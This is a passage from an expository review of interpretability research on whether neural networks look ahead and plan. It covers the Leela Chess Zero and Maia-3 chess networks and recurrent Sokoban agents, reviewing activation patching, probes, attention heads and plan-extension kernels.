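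Pairs of mazes like the two versions of the 3-by-3 example could help separate these explanations. The mazes in each pair differ in one connection next to the goal, which changes the correct first step. Activation patching between them could show where information about that distant connection affects the choice of first step, and whether it passes through a representation of the cells along the route. Evidence of search would also have to show that the network represents the rejected branch.

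## Chess: evidence that a network looks ahead

Two chess positions that differ by a single pawn can have different best first moves, much like the two versions of the 3-by-3 maze. Researchers have used such pairs to test whether a chess network represents moves several turns ahead. Most of this work concerns the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela.

### Leela without its search program

When Leela plays normally, a search program explores a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests which moves to explore first and estimates who will win. Interpretability researchers turn the search off and study the network alone. Given a position, the network assigns each legal move a probability in a single pass. These probabilities are called its *policy*.

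Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. They report that it has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, count about 95 million. The network is a transformer with one position per board square, so its residual stream has 64 vectors, and every square can attend to every other. Unlike the models trained on chess transcripts, it receives the pieces directly, labelled as the player's own or the opponent's.

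The network scores a move using only the final vectors of two squares, the *source* s, where the piece starts, and the *target* t, where it lands:

score(s → t) = a(x_s) · b(x_t),

where a and b are small learned networks. Since the final layer ties each move to its squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might store future moves on their squares too.

The policy is strong enough that a bot using nothing else reached a rating above 2600 on the Lichess website. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that BT4, a later and larger Leela network, scored 97.0% on mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% on mate-in-five puzzles, which take nine turns counting both players'.

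None of this shows that the network looks ahead. During training, its policy learned to match how often the search program visited each move. The network could do this either by carrying out some of the search internally or by learning which arrangements of pieces the search tends to favour.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions in which simple patterns would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They kept a puzzle only if:

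- a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the solver's moves more than 10% probability;
- the main network gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal move is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. A player who considered only Black's reply would see only that White's first move loses a knight.

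For each puzzle, the researchers also made a corrupted version by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They chose changes that cut the main network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but had little effect on the weaker network. In the example, the change puts a piece on H6, where it blocks the rook's path to the king, so the sacrifice no longer works.

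### Patching the squares of later moves

The researchers then patched vectors from the corrupted version into a run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In early layers, the altered square mattered most, since the two versions had hardly begun to differ elsewhere. In late layers, the first move's target (G6 in the example) mattered most, as expected from the way the network scores moves. In between, the third move's target (H4) became important. Patching it after layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move with a probability of 50%, the odds would fall from 1 to e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15, which makes the new probability

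0.15 / (1 + 0.15) ≈ 13%.

For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares other than these three averaged only 0.55, even though it was the highest of about 61 values.

The opponent's move showed no such effect when it landed on a separate square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious to need much processing, or the patch may suppress the opponent's best reply, which would not make the first move look worse.

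### Heads that connect later moves to the first

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, something must carry information from H4 to G6. Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and found that L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

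Setting this one weight alone to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. An effect this large from a single weight is remarkable, even in a minority of puzzles, because the whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights.

This result depends on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the effects of patching were similar but generally weaker. For head L12H12, however, removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing that single weight, so the head may do something else in these positions.

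Other heads each attend along the moves of one type of piece. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after the third move. In the example, the network could use rook heads to compute that a rook on H4 would attack the king.

To test this, the researchers blocked all attention to the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that makes that move, except for the connection to the piece's source square. They left that connection intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking attention in the heads for other pieces, or to a random square instead, had little effect.

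### Predicting the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target from the network's activations. Given the first target t₁, it scores every square y by comparing two vectors:

score(y) = (U x_y) · (V x_t₁) + c,

where U and V are learned grids of weights and c is a learned constant. The formula copies the way L12H12 computes its attention weights, but the researchers trained the probe from scratch. After layer 12, it found the right square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A second probe, of the same form, predicts the source square from the target.

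The 15% shows that the probe alone does not account for the 92%, but it is probably a low floor in Garg's sense. A predictor given the squares each piece could reach, and which of them lay near the enemy king, would presumably do better. Without such a baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 92% reflects information about a future move.

Jenner and colleagues conclude that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. They acknowledge that they examined only one line of play per puzzle, that they selected positions likely to require look-ahead, and that they can't say what algorithm the network uses. They also kept only puzzles the network solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

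### Seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. It examined the fifth move and, using 2,200 further puzzles, the seventh, which is the solver's fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh, accuracy was low but higher than for a probe on a random network. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Cruz considers the seventh move close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

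How much a later move mattered depended on where the preceding moves had landed. Cruz labels each sequence by its target squares, using the same letter when two moves share a target:

| Targets of three successive moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
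| A, C, C | The opponent moves, and the solver captures that piece | Weak |

The order was roughly the same for the first to third moves as for the third to fifth. L12H12 also followed this order, and in longer lines it seemed to bring information to the first target from both the third and fifth moves. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network has learned a general mechanism and applies it at several distances.

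L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's move lands on a separate square, no single head has a strong effect.

### Does the network compare lines of play?

To test whether the network considers several lines at once, Cruz used 609 puzzles that had two good solutions, each with a probability of about one half. The first and third moves of the two lines went to four different squares. When he patched the target square of one line's third move, the other line's first move often became more likely.

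This is good evidence that the network uses later moves from both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them internally. Probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Suppose that A and B each have 48%, and that a patch lowers B's score by 1 without touching A's. B's weight is multiplied by e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and A's new probability is

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18 + 0.04) ≈ 69%.

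The network could therefore evaluate each line separately and compare them only in the final softmax. This is consistent with Cruz's finding that L12H12 carries information within each line without mixing the two.

One could call this a minimal form of search, since several lines contribute and the best one determines the move. A chess engine's search also considers different replies by the opponent, revises its evaluation of a move when it finds a good reply, and chooses which line to explore next. Cruz found that probes could read information about the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they were separate from the squares of the solver's moves. He also says he can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

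### Solutions that disappear before the output

Even if look-ahead finds the winning move, the network might not play it. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this by adapting the logit lens to Leela. The logit lens normally applies a network's final scoring step directly to an earlier vector, but this doesn't work for Leela because it rescales its residual stream after every attention and MLP layer. They therefore set the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers to zero but kept the rescaling.

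Policies read after different layers of the network played against one another. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the policy read after layer 5 was rated 993, the one after layer 10 was rated 1,082, the one after layer 13 was rated 1,670, and the full network was rated 2,268. The sharp improvement began just after the layers in which patching the third move's target had its largest effect.

In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. In one, a rook sacrifice on g4 had 88% of the probability after layer 10 but only 12% at the output, where a quieter rook move had a higher probability. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's other figures imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 were forgotten puzzles. Applying filters like those of Jenner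 and colleagues to the larger Lichess collection left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

An intermediate layer might have found these moves by luck, or through a crude preference for checks and captures. The correct move was a check in 76.9% of the filtered forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9%. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests, with these results:

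- Patching the third move's target had an unusually large effect on the probability that remained for the correct move, though smaller than in solved puzzles.
- Removing the single weight in L12H12 had more effect than removing all the others in 61.6% of forgotten puzzles.
- A probe found the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Another test used forgotten puzzles where patching showed signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Removing the single weight in L12H12 took the move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, which connects the mechanism directly to the intermediate solution, but only in a minority of cases. In the rest, other heads may carry the same information, or the network may have favoured the move for reasons unrelated to look-ahead.

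### Does a preference for safety override the solution?

The output usually replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so most of the reversals happened in the final MLP layer. Sandmann and colleagues propose that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution.

To measure such preferences, they used formulas from an older version of the Stockfish engine that score properties of a position, such as the safety of the king. For a property c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over all legal moves, weighted by the layer's policy π:

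preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)].

Earlier layers gave more weight to threats against the opponent, while later ones gave more weight to the player's own safety. The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to calculate which change to the activations would most alter each preference, and edited the activations to make the network give less weight to safety. The best edit, made after layer 13, reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles. Edits using random vectors helped much less.

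The experiment shows that making the network less cautious often restores the solution. It is weaker evidence that caution caused the loss, because puzzles tend to reward aggressive play. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than prevent an override. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know how the network implements the preference.

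They do rule out one other explanation, that training had taught the network to prefer the wrong move in these positions. When they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The network's estimate of who will win also favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, so the policy failed to use information that was present in other parts of the same network.

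### Replacing layers with sparse features

The experiments so far concern a few squares and heads. *Tracing the Thought* attempts to trace the whole computation in BT4, which has 15 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 32 heads per layer. Its researchers trained a sparse replacement for every MLP and attention layer, each with 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. For the MLP layers they used transcoders. For attention, each feature h has its own attention pattern A and reads one number from every square. Its activation on square i is

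z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j),

where w is a learned vector. The terms of the sum show how much each square j contributed.

The replacements are only moderately faithful. The average size of the error was less than 30% of the original output's for every layer, and the replacements explained more than 60% of the variation. Attention in the middle layers was the hardest to reproduce. These figures describe one layer at a time, and errors could build up if all 30 replacements ran together. However, the researchers tested individual features by editing the original network's residual stream, so the measured effects on its moves don't depend on running the replacements.

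They checked some feature descriptions against short programs, which the studies of Maia-3 features did not do. A feature for an opposing knight was right every time. One for a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen had a precision of 71.5% but a recall of 11.6%, so it missed most of the cases its description covers.

Their main case study is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on H7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The researchers traced three influences on the mating move:

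1. Three attention features carry the information that White's bishop on D3 protects the queen on H7. Blocking this connection reduced the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger edit, which subtracted each feature's contribution twice, reduced it to 0.7%.
2. Another feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends. Copying its activation to H7, as though Black's rook defended the pawn, reduced the probability to 9.3%.
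3. A feature detects White's own pawn on G2, which has no part in the mate. Removing that feature raised the probability to 90.6%, about the same as removing the pawn from the board.

The second edit is the most informative, because the network reacted as a chess player would if the rook really defended H7. The 0.7% figure is weaker evidence about ordinary play, since subtracting a feature twice does more than remove it. The researchers infer from the third result that BT4 overestimates how much it needs to defend, which resembles the safety preference that Sandmann and colleagues describe. But a mate in one requires little look-ahead, so the case study mostly concerns attack and defence on the current board.

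A shorter example bears more directly on later moves. The position has the same solution as the worked puzzle, a knight sacrifice on G6 followed by a rook mate on H4. Features for a rook attack were active on H4, and a feature in the last layer brought information from there to G6. This agrees with the account of Jenner and colleagues, although the network was different and the method did not start from L12H12.

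### What "parallel reasoning" means in Leela

The researchers also compared the features behind the network's two favourite moves. For each move, they took the 100 features with the most influence and divided the number that both moves shared by the number in either set:

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
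| The two moves nearly tied | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

They then removed features one at a time and recorded how much later features changed. When one move was clearly preferred, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and those for the other move by only 1.8%. They conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

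The measurements show that largely separate features support different moves. But the network calculates each move's score from that move's source and target squares, so much of this separation would probably appear even if the network never represented a later move. Processing moves in parallel is also not the same as searching. The moves influence each other only weakly, which suggests that the network does little to compare them before the final step, at least in clear-cut positions.

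### Deeper heads at higher skill levels

If stronger play requires more look-ahead, a network might use more of its layers when it plays at a higher level. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) tested where computation happens in Maia-3, the model of human players whose features Monroe and colleagues examined. Maia-3 takes a player's Elo rating as an input, so researchers can change the skill level it imitates without changing its weights. The version in this study has 23 million parameters and 8 layers, each with 16 attention heads.

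Litman ablated each head in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. He then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the size of its heads' effects:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect.

If layers 2 and 6 had equal effects and the others had none, the average depth would be 4. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, the change was 0.52 to 0.55 layers. These figures come from positions where the attack was the network's first choice at every rating.

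One head in an early layer contributed about the same at every rating. Two heads in later layers, L5H2 and L7H12, became four to eight times as influential on the knight attacks and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. L5H2 attends along knight moves, often connecting a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack both it and another piece.

Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to deeper layers, so the shift is not specific to tactics. It did not grow with the number of moves to checkmate. Litman measured how much further the solution shifted than the best other move in the same position, and the difference was 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. The checkmate results don't support the idea that the deeper heads look further ahead, and these heads may instead recognise more specialised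 arrangements of pieces. Litman does note a parallel with human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

Much of the evidence from Leela has a similar alternative explanation. A knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook is a familiar combination, and Leela may have learned to recognise it as a whole. If it stores part of the pattern on G6 and part on H4, damaging H4 would disrupt recognition. A head that connected the two squares would help assemble the pattern, and a probe could learn that H4 belongs to it. Leela could therefore produce all three of Jenner and colleagues' main results without working out what happens after a move.

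The network may still have looked ahead, even if it recognised the combination from training. It counts as look-ahead if H4 holds the information that a rook can go there after Black's capture, and this information leads the network to play the knight move. If H4 holds only a fact about the current board, such as that a rook can reach it, the network has not looked ahead. The experiments show that H4 holds important information, but they don't fully establish which kind.

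The weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, failed to find the solver's moves and barely reacted to the corruptions, so patterns simple enough for a network of that size to learn can't explain the results. But a network with more than 200 times as many parameters could have learned many subtler patterns.

The test on piece-specific heads is stronger evidence of look-ahead. Across the puzzles, the network relied on connections that would matter once the piece had moved, even though it had not moved yet (in the example, the rook is still on D4). Blocking the heads for other pieces did little damage. The control with a random square is less convincing, because most squares have nothing to do with the combination. A fairer control would use another square that the same piece could reach.

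Separating puzzles by whether the first two moves share a target square tests whether the effects come only from captures on that square. When the targets differ, most of the effects remain but are weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 is no longer especially important. Cruz found that similar mechanisms handle moves at different distances ahead, which is evidence against the network having memorised each long combination separately. The network could still be stringing together short patterns, such as a sacrifice followed by an attack elsewhere.

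The corrupted positions also show that Leela can respond when one changed square ruins a combination, which a crude pattern detector would miss. But Jenner and colleagues kept only corruptions that greatly changed Leela's preferred move, so their experiment can't show how often Leela misses such a change. It would help to test Leela on all small changes that make a combination fail, or, as Cruz suggests, on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns could mislead it. None of these chess studies tried the more direct test of writing a different third move into the network and checking whether Leela switches to a first move that prepares for it.

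## Sokoban: how a network represents and builds a plan

Researchers have written different plans into Sokoban-playing networks to see whether the agent follows them, a test the chess studies lacked. They have also found many of the weights that build the plan, which nobody has done for Leela or the maze transformers.

### One wrong push

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle on a grid of floor squares and walls. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it, as long as the square beyond the box has no wall or other box. The player can't pull boxes. To solve a level, the player has to get every box onto a target.

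The level below has one box and one target. Walls surround its 25 squares, and each square's name gives its row and column, counting from 0.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Row 1 | floor | **box** | floor | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | floor | floor | **wall** | floor | floor |
| Row 3 | floor | floor | floor | **target** | floor |
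| Row 4 | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

To push the box up, the player stands on (2,1) and walks up into the box, which moves to (0,1), against the outer wall. To push it back down, the player would have to stand above it, inside the wall, so the box can now only slide along the top row. The target is in row 3, so this one push has made the level unsolvable. A push to the left would likewise trap the box in column 0.

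The levels in the studies have four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. Boxes can block one another, so the order of the pushes matters as well as their direction.

### An agent with no built-in model

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search program. They trained it by reinforcement learning. At each step the network outputs a probability for every action and an estimate of the reward still to come, and training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated. In the version that later researchers analyzed, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step.

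The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent and convolutional, not a transformer. The main version works as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers encode the picture of the board as a grid of numbers.
2. Three recurrent layers process the grid. Each has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board.
3. A layer updates every square from the 3-by-3 block around it, using the encoded picture, the output of the previous layer and its own earlier output. The first layer also receives the output of the last one.
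4. The three layers run three times before each move, with the same weights each time. Each run is a *tick*, so nine layer updates precede every move.
5. A final network reads the whole grid and produces the action. The recurrent layers keep their state for the next move.

Within a layer, the update at each square is

c′ = f × c + i × j, and then h = o × tanh(c′).

Here c is the layer's memory and h is its *hidden state*, the output it passes on. The layer computes f, i, j and o by convolution. Since f and j lie between 0 and 1, they can shut off a signal, while i and o can also be negative.

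After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while an agent designed around forward simulations solved 84%. But a large convolutional network with no recurrence solved 96%, so a high score on these levels doesn't require repeated computation over many steps.

### More time before the first move

Guez and colleagues then forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, so the agents gained only extra computation. This improved their results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler recurrent network that lacked the grid layout.

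Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released their own copy, with 1.29 million parameters. Its solve rate on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3% with extra steps, peaking at six. The 4.7% gain quoted in papers is in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 6%.

The gain is a net figure. With six extra steps, the agent newly solved 6.9% of all levels and newly failed 2.2%. In the newly solved levels, it put its first three boxes on targets later than before and its last box sooner, which suggests that it had been placing the easy boxes too early. In one level, the agent normally began by pushing a box one square to the right, and soon made it impossible for another box to reach its target. After six extra steps, it started with a different box and solved the level.

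The agent also seems to make time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs points. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this *pacing* and tested whether the agent was using it for computation:

- When they forced the agent to stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
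- When they replaced a cycle with an equal number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Thirty steps is the median length of a solution in the training levels.
- They trained new agents that could choose to stand still. As the penalty for doing so fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the agents stood still more often, while the total time they spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant.

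They also trained a probe to read future box pushes from the activations. At the start of a cycle, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at matching times outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them. This difference is weaker evidence than the other results, because a plan with more errors has more room to improve.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the pacing "purposeful". Their evidence shows that it serves a purpose and that training could have reinforced it for that reason, but not that the network represents what it is doing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes.

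Extra time would help any procedure that refines an answer step by step. The agent might be refining a complete route or only its estimate of the best next push, and researchers had to look inside the network to find out which.

### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another DRC agent and looked for two facts about every square. One was whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The other was whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each fact has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never.

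Suppose the agent is about to solve the level above by pushing the box down twice and right twice. The box labels are then "down" on (1,1) and (2,1), "right" on (3,1) and (3,2), and "never" everywhere else. After the first push, the label on (1,1) changes to "never". The labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended.

The smallest probe reads the 32 activations at one square and has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. Most squares are labelled "never", so Bush and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of the five labels instead of measuring accuracy. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw picture. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved their scores, so the network stores most of this information at the square it concerns.

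However, a probe that reads the raw picture one square at a time is a weak baseline, because it gets almost no information about the routes between boxes and targets. A short program that drew the shortest route from each box to the nearest target would be a stronger baseline. It might predict many easy pushes, but it would do worse where boxes obstruct one another.

To watch the plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks. The scores measure agreement with what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the agent was settling on a course of action, but not that the course was getting better. The agent also solved levels more often when given extra time, which suggests that its plans usually improved.

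The decoded pushes can be drawn as arrows on the board, and Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search mainly because of these drawings. In some levels the arrows grew outwards from a box, in others they grew back from a target, and often several paths grew at once. In other cases the network seemed to reject a plan, replacing a short route that would not work with a longer one or reassigning a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. The drawings are their evidence for evaluation. They call this evidence qualitative, and a route might also disappear for a reason unrelated to its consequences.

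### Writing a different plan

Interventions provide firmer evidence that the agent acts on the plan. As in the Othello edits, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for a label to the activations, but here they did so at individual squares. They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that led along it, until the agent had made that move. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent's walk to the boxes in one set of 200 levels, and for pushing a box in another set.

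| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's walk, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between runs. An agent without a plan might also take the longer route if an edit pushed it toward that route and away from the shorter one. The decoded plans help to answer this objection. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probe decoded a new route after the edit, although the edit had specified a direction for only one square of it, so the network had apparently worked out the rest.

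Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the network can also undo such an edit. On a nearly empty board, they used their own probe to write a roundabout route for a box. The agent followed this route for the first four steps, but switched to a shorter one when they stopped editing. The network therefore does not just store a plan at the start and carry it out.

The plan and the benefit from extra time also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps, and found that copies with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given extra time to think. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

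### Channels that hold a path

A probe mixes many channels together and does not show how the network produces what it reads. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that in the network released by Garriga-Alonso's group, single channels already hold the plan. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Number | What the channels hold |
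|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one given direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Paths in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

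The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. If a box-right channel is active on (3,1), the agent will push a box to the right when the box is there. Each direction has several channels, partly because some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50.

The long-term channels matter when two boxes have to pass through the same square. Suppose the first box will be pushed right from that square and the second will later be pushed down from it. While the short-term right channel is active on the square, it keeps the short-term down channel's value low by shutting that channel's gate j. Meanwhile, a long-term down channel stores the later push. When the first box has gone, the right channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the stored push passes into the short-term down channel.

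The network has to turn a box's path into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to move down from the square above it, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down channel one square higher. The agent's channels then add the moves between pushes. Four next-action channels, one per direction, pick out the move at the agent's current square. Four more spread this signal across the whole grid, where the final network reads it.

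### Building a path from both ends

The network builds these paths with convolution kernels, the 3-by-3 grids of weights that determine how much each square takes from itself and its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues call the relevant ones *plan-extension kernels*. For pushes to the right, an idealised version adds this to the channel at row r and column k:

a × right(r, k − 1) + b × right(r, k + 1).

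The first term extends a path forwards. If a box will leave the square on the left by moving right, it will arrive at this square and may continue right. The second term extends a path backwards from a push that the network has already marked further along. Other kernels add turns, and can mark "down" on a square because a push to the right would bring a box there. The weights for turning are smaller, so the network tends to plan a turn only when the box can't go straight on.

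In the level above, the wall at (2,2) leaves two shortest routes. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The following steps are a simplified illustration that uses one channel per direction and leaves out upward and leftward pushes.

| Stage | "Right" is active on | "Down" is active on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,1), (3,2) | (1,1), (2,3) |
| After one extension | (1,1), (1,2), (3,1), (3,2) | (1,1), (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) |
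| After "down" wins at the box | (3,1), (3,2) | (1,1), (2,1) |

The encoder first marks both possible pushes at the box and the two squares from which one push would put a box on the target. The forward kernels then extend the pushes at the box to (1,2) and (2,1), and the backward kernels extend the pushes at the target to (3,1) and (1,3). The forward and backward halves now meet, completing both routes. A search from the box alone would have needed more extensions to reach the target.

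The kernels alone would also mark the target and then the squares beyond it. Targets, boxes and walls prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels. Together, the kernels and these negative values contain part of a *transition model*, a description of how each action changes the board. The network was not given a transition model in training. The kernels encode that pushing a box right moves it one column, and the negative values encode that a box can't enter a wall.

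### Dropping one of two routes

At (1,1), the channels for "right" and "down" are both active, but the box can leave in only one direction. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that at every tick each loses half of the other's value:

| Tick | "Down" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
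| 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.2375 | below zero |

A small lead is enough to eliminate the alternative. The weights in this example are invented, and in the real network each channel also reinforces itself, so the winner need not fade. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this elimination in a level they built with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible after the first move's early ticks, and "down" won during the next two moves because its channel reinforces itself more strongly than the one for "right". When they set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

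The competition is sometimes less decisive. In a similar level from Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, the agent took three steps right, then came back and went left.

Blocked routes disappear in a different way. Put a second wall on (3,1), so that the route through "down" becomes a dead end. The wall holds the "down" channel at −1 on its own square, and the backward kernel passes that value up the path. If each square moves to the average of its own value and that of the next square along, the path changes as follows:

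| Tick | "Down" on (1,1) | "Down" on (2,1) | "Down" on (3,1), the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |

The kernels that build a path also remove it. After three ticks, they have pushed the "down" activation below zero at the box. It no longer inhibits "right", so the network can switch to the other route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in a 20-by-20 level where a path growing back from the target took the wrong branch and ran into a wall. Normally, the negative values moved back to the fork, and the other branch led to a solution. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the path went through the wall. They repeated the test on positions from 512 levels where a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening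 in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other causes of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

### Is this a search?

A plan that forms in this way involves look-ahead. What the network did on the level with two routes also meets this report's narrower definition of search, because it represented both complete routes and kept one. The researchers could disable the part of the network that selected between them. No study of Leela has isolated a step at which one line of play eliminates another.

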